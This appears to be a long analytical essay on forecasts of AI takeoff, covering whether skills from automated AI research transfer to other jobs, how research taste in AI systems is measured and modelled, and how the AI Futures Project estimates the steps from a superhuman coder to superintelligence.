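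The two sides disagree about whether AI developers have more incentive to automate AI research or ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett calculate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more money in automating ordinary jobs. They also note that most of the benefit of research goes to companies other than the one that paid for it. But an AI developer benefits directly when its own research goes faster, without having to find a customer first. It also owns its code and the records of its experiments, whereas it would have to persuade a hospital or a bank to share theirs. These advantages make it likely that developers will try to automate AI research first, but they don't show that the attempt will succeed before AI can do most other remote work.

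### Frictions after human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues start from a later point than Reed. They assume an AI system that already has general human-level ability, and ask what could slow its progress to a system more capable than large organisations of people. The ASI milestone uses a different standard, the best individual people. They describe four routes, which developers could follow at the same time:

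| Route | Main frictions | What might reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, larger models and more data | Good text may run out this decade; spending, energy and chip supply may not keep up | Simulated and AI-generated data; income from AI; greater efficiency |
| New kinds of algorithm | Breakthroughs are unpredictable, and research gets harder as a field matures | AI systems that form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments |
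| Large groups of AI systems | Copies of one system may add little to one another, and errors can spread through the group | Specialised agents; fast communication; cheap extra copies |
| AI that improves AI | Tests may not keep up with systems better than people; experiments still take time | AI-written tests; open-ended goals such as scientific progress |

A deliberate slowdown could affect every route. The report leaves open how large each friction is, but calls the lack of good tests one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. This is close to Reed's objection, and the problem would apply even to a system that was already general.

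The report also considers an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that systems that learn mainly from human writing combine existing concepts well but fail to form new ones. A system trained on as much text as today's systems, but on text that included only the science known before Newton, would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If superintelligence requires new concepts about the physical world, an AI system would have to check them by experiment, and faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or the growth of living organisms. But even if the barrier limited each system, a very large group of them might still outperform human organisations.

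### How far skills transfer

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon after a SAR assume that much of what makes a good researcher is useful in other work. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that when the team began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. If so, a system that learned to manage long research projects would have gained the main skill it lacked for other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore treated going from AI research to all cognitive tasks as only about half as large a step as going from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

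Reinforcement learning experiments offer some support. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics or on web data, with almost no programming in either, raised scores on a set of programming problems from 58.5 to about 83 or 84. Training on ordinary chat improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

Other studies found that gains from training in one subject carry over unevenly to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two AI systems from different developers on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training a system to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems also helped it to pick good code, but training on code helped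 little with mathematics. The weak transfer from code matters because AI companies concentrate on code.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They found that training mostly changed how often a system used each of its existing strategies, though about one response in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained system. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Their theory predicts that a skill transfers when the new task rewards the same strategies, and that performance falls when the task needs strategies that training has suppressed.

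On this account, some skills learned from AI research would transfer to other work better than others. Planning and noticing mistakes are useful almost everywhere, but a surgeon or a negotiator can't make small changes and check a score after each one, as AI agents did on RE-Bench. The experiments used fairly small systems and short tasks with text answers, so they provide little evidence about what a system would learn from months of real research.

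### Where feedback is fast and where it is slow

If skill at AI research transfers only partly to other work, a developer can train the missing skills directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected developers to do this even for research skills, with exercises such as replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment. Automated coders would build the training environments much faster. A system that coded 30 times as fast as an engineer would finish a Mechanize environment that takes an engineer a week to build in about 80 minutes.

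Someone still has to decide what counts as success. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that correct answers are very hard to obtain for some research tasks and could be a major obstacle. They hoped that whatever had worked for coding, which also has qualities that are hard to grade, would work again. How well this extends to other fields depends on how people find out whether an attempt succeeded:

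| Work | What shows success | Rough time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Programming to a clear specification | Automated tests | Seconds to hours |
| Proving theorems | A proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Improving a training algorithm | Scores after a trial run | Hours to weeks |
| Legal or marketing work | Reactions of clients and customers | Days to months |
| Running a restaurant | Profit | Months to years |
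| Developing a drug | Patients' health | Years |

If a skill takes 20 rounds of trial and correction to learn, a system can learn it in less than a day when each round takes an hour, but needs five years when each round takes three months. Extra copies can try more things in each round, and better judgement might reduce the number of rounds from 20 to 5, but five three-month rounds would still take 15 months. The reply about training environments is therefore convincing for programming and mathematics, where rounds are short, but Reed's argument is convincing for restaurants and drugs, where rounds are long.

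How much the slow fields matter depends on the definition of the milestone. TED-AI has to do only remote jobs, which excludes most physical work but includes sales and management. The definition allows three months of preparation, enough for about 90 rounds of feedback in a job that gives it daily but only one in a job with quarterly results. A system without the necessary skills could therefore prepare for many remote jobs in time, though probably not for 95% of them if Reed is right about transfer.

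Reed may also overstate the delay by assuming isolation. AI companies already have many customers, so they can collect data from other fields while they are still automating research. They also do some of their own legal, marketing and communications work, which Reed accepts as an exception. A reader of his essay expected companies to continue with the industries where AI is easiest to introduce, and to gain broader skills from the data. If a slow field needs five years of experience and developers start two years before the SAR arrives, only three years remain. Reed would answer that customers may refuse to share their data and that jobs themselves change as AI enters them.

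### Observations that would favour one view

The order in which AI automates different kinds of work is the easiest part of this view to check. If AI made AI research ten times as fast while people still did most other remote jobs, Erdil and Barnett's prediction would look doubtful. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is weak evidence against the prediction, but a company can double its speed while people still do essential parts of the research. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research.

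Evidence on transfer would have to come from fields that the developer had not trained for. If each new system improved at sales or management about as much as at research, and customers saw the benefit in their own results, that would count against Reed's first step. If benchmark scores in those fields rose but customers noticed little change, that would support his prediction about misleading tests.

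A developer could test more directly whether deployment is needed by training two versions of a system, one with its customers' data from a particular field and one without, and comparing how well they do real work in that field. If the version without the data performed equally well, a takeoff model could leave out deployment in that field. If it did much worse, the takeoff model would need a separate estimate of how fast such data accumulate.

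## Is research taste one skill, and do AI systems have it?

The fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model come from research taste, which the model represents as a single score that rises steadily with an AI system's effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the model's settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The data on how much researchers differ in taste come mainly from small surveys.

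### How much researchers differ

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, compared with the roughly four times Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. If the effects of taste and engineering skill multiply, engineering accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

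Raising every researcher to the level of the best would gain less at a real company than at one staffed entirely by median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain at a real company at 2.5 times, the square root of the 6.25 times for an all-median one. They then allowed for a loss of variety, since copies of one researcher would all have the same blind spots. Their guess, which they called wild, was that this would reduce research speed to between 28% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. At 28%, a company of copies of its best researcher would progress only 70% as fast as the mixed staff it replaced (2.5 × 0.28 = 0.7). If that is possible, some of a company's taste comes from differences between its researchers, which individual scores don't measure.

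The December 2025 model uses a similar figure, 3.7, for how much better a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is than the median one. Answers from a later survey of twelve people were used to check the shape of the curve. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so the factor between the 90th percentile and the best researcher should equal the factor between the median and the best, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

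This is a weak check, and the authors warned readers not to rely on it. If each standard deviation added the same amount of taste instead of multiplying it, the ratio would be about 0.8 to 0.9. It is hard to distinguish that from 0.95 using twelve people's impressions of their colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers, but pay depends on engineering skill, reputation and competition for staff as well as taste.

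### Extending the scale beyond people

The surveys at least concern people whom the respondents have met. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would be two median-to-top jumps above the best human, where there is nobody to ask about. Each curve in this table gives the median researcher a score of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a score of 3.7:

| How taste rises | Best human (3.1 standard deviations) | One jump higher (6.2) | Two jumps higher (9.3) |
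|---|---|---|---|
| Each jump multiplies taste by 3.7 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 51 |
| Each jump adds 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Each jump adds half as much as the last | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

In the model, research effort is proportional to taste, so a SIAR is about nine times as valuable under the top curve as under the bottom one. The AI Futures Model follows the top curve until taste nears a limit, and the value of that limit is also a guess.

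In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people. They compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They saw no sign that the benefits of taste level off among top researchers, and thought it would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive had reached the maximum. They reasoned that the unknown part of the scale is probably about as large as the known part. If there were a thousand or a million Earths, they suggested, someone on one of them might have ten times the taste of our best researcher. AI systems could go further, since their designers aren't limited to human brains.

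It is reasonable to think that the best living researcher is below the maximum, but this is very little evidence of how far below. The model's bell curve doesn't support the tenfold figure either. If everyone's taste followed that curve, with a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, the best person on a million Earths would be only about twice as good as the best on ours. For a tenfold gap, taste would have to vary much more across humanity than it does within an AI company. That may well be true, since most people couldn't do AI research at all, but the surveys of company staff provide no evidence about it.

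Choosing experiments well also can't produce a thousandfold gain by itself unless good experiments are extremely rare. If one in 20 of the experiments a company considers is worth running, a perfect judge does at most 20 times as well as someone who picks from the list at random. To do much better, an AI system would have to think of experiments that weren't on the list, or learn far more from each result. An AI system could have any one of these three abilities without the others.

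### Taste as knowledge that goes out of date

In a discussion of the model, Oly Sourbut described taste as closer to local knowledge than to general intelligence. In his account, research is exploration, and researchers plan experiments using rules of thumb about which ones will be informative. They learn these rules from earlier experiments, either first-hand or through textbooks and conversations with experts. The rules carry over only partly to new problems. As a field advances, its researchers move further from those earlier experiments, and their taste loses value unless they keep learning.

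Sourbut gave no equations, but a simple version shows how much this account would change a takeoff model. Let K be the stock of taste, X the number of experiments a year, *s* the taste gained from each experiment, *g* the speed at which the field advances, and δ the share of taste lost for each unit of advance:

dK/dt = sX − δgK

Suppose the field advances in proportion to taste times experiments, so that g = cKX, where *c* is a constant. Taste stops rising when gains equal losses, which happens at

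K = √(s/(δc))

The number of experiments cancels out, because a company that runs ten times as many learns ten times as much, but its old knowledge also goes out of date ten times as fast. To double its taste, the company has to learn four times as much from each experiment.

The outlook for AI taste could be better than this for two reasons. First, improvements get harder to find, so the same research effort changes the field less and existing taste stays useful for longer. Second, AI systems could pool their experience. A human researcher learns mainly from a small share of the field's experiments, while every copy of an AI system could learn from all of them if the developer kept updating it. Pooling has the same effect as a large increase in *s* in the equation.

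Sourbut argues that to predict an AI system's research taste, a forecaster needs to know not only its effective compute but also how far taste carries over within a field and how quickly AI systems learn from few examples. He expects research to improve that learning speed at a different rate from effective compute, partly because improvements in effective compute are easier to verify. He also suspects that thinking longer about an experiment soon stops helping until new results come in. An AI system that has read every paper might start with good taste and then lose it as automated research moves beyond what people have published. A model that leaves this out could forecast a takeoff that starts too late and then moves too fast.

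### Taste as judgement on larger tasks

Kwa, whose eight-parameter model has no separate measure of taste, has suggested that coding and taste may be two ends of a single range from small tasks to large ones. A programmer who decides which of three possible bugs to look for first is making a small research decision. Designing an experiment takes the same kind of judgement on a scale of days, and choosing a research programme takes it on a scale of years.

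If Kwa is right, a forecaster could use one time-horizon trend to predict when AI systems will acquire both skills. An AI system that can manage month-long projects would need a horizon 24 times as long to manage a two-year research programme. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months at four months per doubling, before allowing for any acceleration from AI. Evidence of faster progress in coding would also be evidence of faster progress in taste. But a time horizon measures how large a task an AI system can finish, not how good its choices are, so the takeoff model would still need another measure for systems that surpass the best researchers.

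*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into two parts. Strategic taste is choosing a problem and noticing when an odd result deserves attention. Tactical taste is designing an experiment that separates the possible explanations and interpreting an unclear outcome. The paper leaves open how closely the two are related. Kwa's suggestion implies that AI systems should acquire tactical taste first, because tactical decisions are smaller. Sourbut's account implies the same order, but the reason is that tactical decisions come up often and researchers soon learn whether they were right. To tell the two accounts apart, someone would have to compare an AI system's decisions of the same size in a field that has changed a lot since the system was trained and in one that hasn't. *TastyBench* lists as an open question whether AI taste loses value as a field changes.

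### Early tests of AI judgement

The first large study of AI research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used AI systems from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

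The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers' scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI system's earlier advantage disappeared. Its ideas had sounded more promising than they turned out to be. Anyone who measures taste by asking experts to rate proposals therefore risks giving credit for ideas that only sound promising.

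Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) by using existing results. They gave AI systems two research ideas and asked which had performed better in experiments. General-purpose AI systems did no better than chance. But when they trained a system on about 6,000 such pairs and let it search for papers, it was right 77% of the time. On ideas in language processing it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. This suggests that developers can train at least one part of taste directly, as they have trained coding. The experts' score is also surprising, since one might expect specialists to beat chance if top researchers choose experiments three times as well as ordinary ones.

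A commenter on the AI Futures Model interpreted these three studies as showing that AI systems from around 2024 already had roughly the research taste of a doctoral student at a leading university. That estimate seems generous, given what happened when people carried out the ideas and how poorly general-purpose systems predicted results.

Mahajan and colleagues used citations instead of experimental results. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. They then gave AI systems short descriptions of the ideas and asked which of two projects a researcher should pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking, even when the question mentioned citations. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. The systems did poorly even though all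 three came out more than a year after the papers and could have been trained on some of them.

The paper concluded only that these systems did not have superhuman taste. It had no human scores for comparison, and citations also depend on how famous the researchers are and how much compute they had. Every paper in the set had been published, so the test also couldn't show whether an AI system recognises an idea that will fail.

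A reader proposed testing an AI system by giving it a summary of a field as it stood when the system's training ended, asking for about five research topics, and comparing them with what researchers did next. Human researchers from other fields could take the same test. It would measure the ability to think of experiments and to choose among them. But an AI system would score well for predicting what researchers decided to study, even if they chose badly.

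### Agreement with experienced researchers

In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reported a test that did include a human comparison. Two of its three authors work at Anthropic, and the third did the work as an Anthropic fellow. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the answers to each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

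Before these discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when a researcher was strongly confident. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

The highest-scoring AI system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best systems at carrying out long tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the systems. The results suggest that a system's skill at carrying out research is a poor predictor of whether it agrees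 with researchers about what to study. This is some evidence against Kwa's suggestion, although most of the tasks on which these systems excel are much smaller than a research project.

Part of the AI systems' poor performance came from two biases in how they compared proposals. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some systems' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The systems also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would get about half of them right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the AI systems' average score on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

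Fable 5 also improved when it thought for longer, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. None of the other four systems in that comparison improved consistently. Seeing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some systems but not others. Baig and colleagues found that systems often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, which is a way to predict opinions without judging the research.

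The recorded discussions also show why experienced people disagree about research:

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would show, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
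| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The largest group of disagreements was about facts that experiments could settle, and another 9% came from gaps in knowledge. This fits Sourbut's account, in which taste depends on knowing a particular field. But 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. More field knowledge would not necessarily resolve these disagreements, and a single taste score hides them.

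The test has the same weakness as the first study of AI ideas, because nobody carried out the proposals. An AI system with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The results are good evidence that most current AI systems can't replace experienced safety researchers as judges of proposals, but weaker evidence about how much progress a company would make by following an AI system's choices.

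### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports better results for smaller decisions. It describes 129 moments from Anthropic researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. In each, the researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour that didn't help. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's next step. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the one from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

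These percentages don't show that Claude had overtaken the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative might beat a known mistake. The rise of 13 points in about five months is more informative, since every model faced the same moments. But Anthropic ran the test itself and used a Claude model as the judge, so some of the rise could come from newer models giving answers that the judge happens to rate higher.

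AI systems thus appear to be better at choosing the next step in an investigation than at choosing between whole projects. Kwa and Sourbut would both predict this, though the comparison is rough because the two tests differ in many ways. The difference suggests that a single taste score could be misleading in a takeoff model. A system with good tactical taste would save compute by wasting fewer experiments, while people still set the direction. The model would show research as partly automated, but more tactical skill alone might never turn the system into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

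### Whole research projects

Running a research project from start to finish takes both taste and coding. Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude doing this in April 2026. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker AI system can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger system did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed every hypothesis and designed every experiment themselves.

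People had still chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large systems that Anthropic deploys. The agents also had perhaps eight to ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. Because the agents could check their score after each attempt, they could make up for mediocre choices by trying more things. If they chose experiments only half as well as people but ran ten times as many, they would still get five times as much done. A company can't do this when each experiment takes a large share of its chips, which is when taste matters most in the AI Futures Model.

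OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that people continued to set its research priorities. The claim is therefore mostly about carrying out research, and doesn't establish how good the system's research taste is.

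Later that month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for no human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An AI system would identify the problem itself only at level 5, and Anthropic found that Claude had not reached that level in any area. The index could therefore rise much further while people still made all the strategic decisions.

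Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these. Until they do, the most striking numbers about AI-led research will still come from the companies that sell AI systems.

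Outsiders have found engineering easier to check than research taste. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI used AI systems to estimate these times and treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have written less code or written it differently. Longer contributions also aren't always more valuable.

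People also report this difference between speed and value in their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for data they barely need. Even the lower figures may be too high, because developers in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Someone with good taste would spend the extra capacity on more valuable work, but if people spend it on low-value tasks, counts of code or completed tasks can rise quickly while research speeds up much less.

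### If AI taste stays poor

Anthropic doubts that poor research taste in AI systems would hold progress back for long. It argues that great new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If AI does the rest of the work, each researcher can direct far more research. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be like explaining jokes or solving riddles, which AI systems once couldn't do but later learned. But it accepts that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more compute and data, and might require a new type of AI system.

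The first argument supports a research speedup of at most about 15 times, Lifland's limit on gains from coding alone. A speedup that large would still transform the industry. But if taste stalled below the human level, more compute and better code could keep improving AI systems while people still chose the research direction, and the forecast SAR date would be too early.

The similarity to jokes and riddles is encouraging but weak evidence, because developers had plenty of examples of both. Wen and colleagues trained their system on thousands of pairs of published results. There are far fewer examples of research programmes that ran for several years, and companies rarely publish the failures.

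None of the tests so far measures how much more progress an AI system's choices produce from the same experiment compute, which is the quantity the model needs. Kwa thought that experiments on taste had become possible and said that he and another researcher, David Rein, were thinking about how to run one. An experimenter could give people and AI systems the same research problem and the same amount of compute, and have the same AI coder implement their choices. The difference in results would come mainly from taste. The experimenter could repeat the test with larger decisions to check Kwa's suggestion, and in a field that had changed since the AI system's training to check Sourbut's.

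## What the steps from automated coding to superintelligence assume

Without good measurements of AI research taste, forecasters have to guess how hard each stage of takeoff will be. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their guesses in April 2025. They assumed that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and divided the remaining progress into three steps, from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), then to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated each step in human-only years, the time it would take today's human researchers with no AI help and no extra compute. Then they worked out how much AI would shorten it.

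| Step | Median human-only years (80% interval) | AI R&D uplift, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The median human-only times for the steps add up to 118 years, and the median calendar times add up to about nine months. The median for all the steps together is longer, at 13 months, because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes.

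### How a century of research fits into months

The forecast has uplift rise exponentially during each step. If a step takes H human-only years, and uplift rises from u₀ to u₁ by the same proportion with each unit of progress, the calendar time is

t = H × (1/u₀ − 1/u₁) / ln(u₁/u₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The forecast doesn't print this formula, but it reproduces the published times. Four human-only years between uplifts of 5 and 25 take 0.4 years, and the 15% chance of no gap brings the median down to about 0.3. The formula also gives 0.3 years for the second step and 0.16 for the third.

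Uplift averages about 10 over the first step, 64 over the second and 594 over the third. The third step takes half as long as the second, though it requires five times as much research. If uplift stayed at 25 after the SAR, the second step would take nine months and the third nearly four years. A short takeoff thus depends as much on the large uplifts as on the number of human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only years in their simulation but kept the uplifts fixed for lack of time, so their ranges leave out much of the uncertainty.

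### From coder to researcher

For the first step, they considered four possible differences between an SC and a SAR:

| What the SC lacks | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 |
| Research skills that need new training environments, but no more compute than the SC needed | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Research skills that need substantially more training compute | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |
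| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |

In the 25% case, the developer spends the two years designing, building and testing exercises that teach research, such as managing a team of AI coders. Training on these exercises could also take much more compute. A system might have to practise on large research projects that last for years of its own working time, whereas the SC practised on coding projects that last months. With no new chips, the developer would have to wait for algorithms efficient enough to do this training on the chips it already has.

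The scientific obstacle might be poor data efficiency, or a training method that needs a clear right answer to every task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would take years, not decades, to solve such a problem. They pointed to the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns games from far less practice, and estimated that this took about a decade. They also argued that most obstacles to a SAR in 2027 would have prevented an SC in 2027. That is convincing for obstacles that coding and research share, but this case is about obstacles that affect only research.

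The method also applies the same uplift to all four cases. At an average uplift of 10, work that would take humans alone five years takes six months, whether the developer is building training environments or looking for a new theory of learning. But an SC is mainly a programmer, and in the forecast, human scientists direct it. If it only doubled the speed of the scientific work, five years of that work would take two and a half years. The first step would then have at least a 15% chance of lasting more than two and a half years, whereas the published forecast gives only a 10% chance that it lasts more than 0.95 years.

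### Where the uplifts come from

An SC's uplift of 5 comes from multiplying several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, while the supply of chips still limits experiments. The largest gain, 1.5 to 3 times, comes from concentrating those chips. If a company today gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go nearly five times as fast. Smaller experiments add a factor of 1.2 to 2, fewer wasted runs another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. Identical AI coders may share blind spots, which would reduce the uplift by up to 20%. Together these factors come to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

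The same method gave an uplift of 417 for a SAR. The forecasters thought this was too high and used two other methods:

- The first starts with the company's own researchers working 30 times as fast. Each has only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, which the forecasters guess would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples this, making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, and the loss of variety roughly halves it. The result is 26.
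- The second starts from a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of everyone, each working 30 times as fast. On average they expected AI progress to go five times as fast. The forecasters doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from extra training compute, then multiplied by 2.5 for ability, which gave 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. The survey answers were also inconsistent. When the five people estimated individual gains, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their estimates multiplied to 14 instead of 5.

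Limits on parallel research could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and development, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for such limits, since they expect 30 times as many researchers to only triple the speed of research. If the extra researchers added no speed, the uplifts from the SAR onwards would all be a third as large, because each builds on the last. The final two steps would then take about 16 months instead of five and a half.

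The forecast multiplies the SAR's figure of 25 by about 10 for a SIAR, and by a further 8 for ASI. The factor of 10 is roughly the square of 3.25, the gap in taste between a company's median and best researchers in the forecasters' small survey. Both factors are based on the assumption that gains measured between human researchers continue at the same or a slightly lower rate well beyond the best human.

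### From the best human researcher to a superintelligent one

Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know even how to ask about human-only years. Kokotajlo had some ideas about the first step, and Lifland extrapolated them to the later steps.

The extrapolation uses a research stock, the total research done so far, measured in years of work at the 2025 pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a stock of 10 years when AI matches the company's median researcher, and that people would need five more years to build a SAR. Progress from the median researcher to the best one would therefore multiply the stock by 1.5. A SIAR is two median-to-top jumps above the best human, so the stock has to grow by that factor twice more:

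15 × 1.5² = 33.75

The step from SAR to SIAR takes about 19 years (33.75 minus 15). If the first jump had taken 10 years instead of five, it would have doubled the stock from 10 to 20. Two more doublings would bring the stock to 80, and the step would take 60 years (80 minus 20).

The rule assumes that equal proportional increases in research always bring equal proportional gains in skill. The forecasters said returns should fall over time, but they ignored this for the SAR-to-SIAR step because they expected the effect to be small. The initial stock is also a quick estimate. With everything else the same, the step would take 30 years if the stock were 5 years instead of 10, and 14 years if it were 20. A smaller stock lengthens the later steps because five years of research is then a larger proportional increase, which every later jump has to repeat.

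The estimates imply a value of *r*, here the number of times uplift doubles each time the research stock doubles. From SAR to SIAR, uplift doubles 3.3 times while the stock doubles about 1.2 times, so *r* is about 2.8. In the last step, uplift doubles three times and the stock 1.9 times, so *r* is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later gave these values as 2.77 and 1.56. Both values are above 1, so the median case accelerates all the way to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland put Davidson's later estimate at 1.2, which would give a much weaker acceleration, but they chose higher values to allow for new capabilities.

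The forecasters at FutureSearch expected the SAR-to-SIAR step to need less research than the main forecast did, with a median of 11.5 human-only years, but to take longer, with a median of one calendar year. Dividing the first median by the second gives an average uplift of about 12, compared with 64 in the main forecast. Forecasters who agree about how much research remains can therefore still disagree severalfold about how fast it will go.

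### Why the upper bounds are so large

The extremely long upper bounds come from compounding. The forecast gives an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years for the jump from the median researcher to the best. If that jump takes 1 year, the research stock grows by a tenth per jump, and the SAR-to-SIAR step, which spans two more jumps, takes 2.3 years. If it takes 25 years, the stock grows 3.5-fold per jump, from 10 to 35 after the first jump and to 429 after the third, so the step takes about 394 years. These results are close to the published bounds of 2.3 and 380 years.

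The last step repeats the multiplication, and its number of jumps is also uncertain. If the first jump takes 25 years and everything else is at its median, the step takes about 18,000 years. If the first jump is at its median but the number of further jumps is the highest in the forecasters' interval, it takes about 15,000 years. With a 25-year first jump and the highest number of further jumps, it takes about 60 billion years. The simulation's 90th percentile is a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high. But they find it conceivable that software progress could slow dramatically before ASI if training compute never increased.

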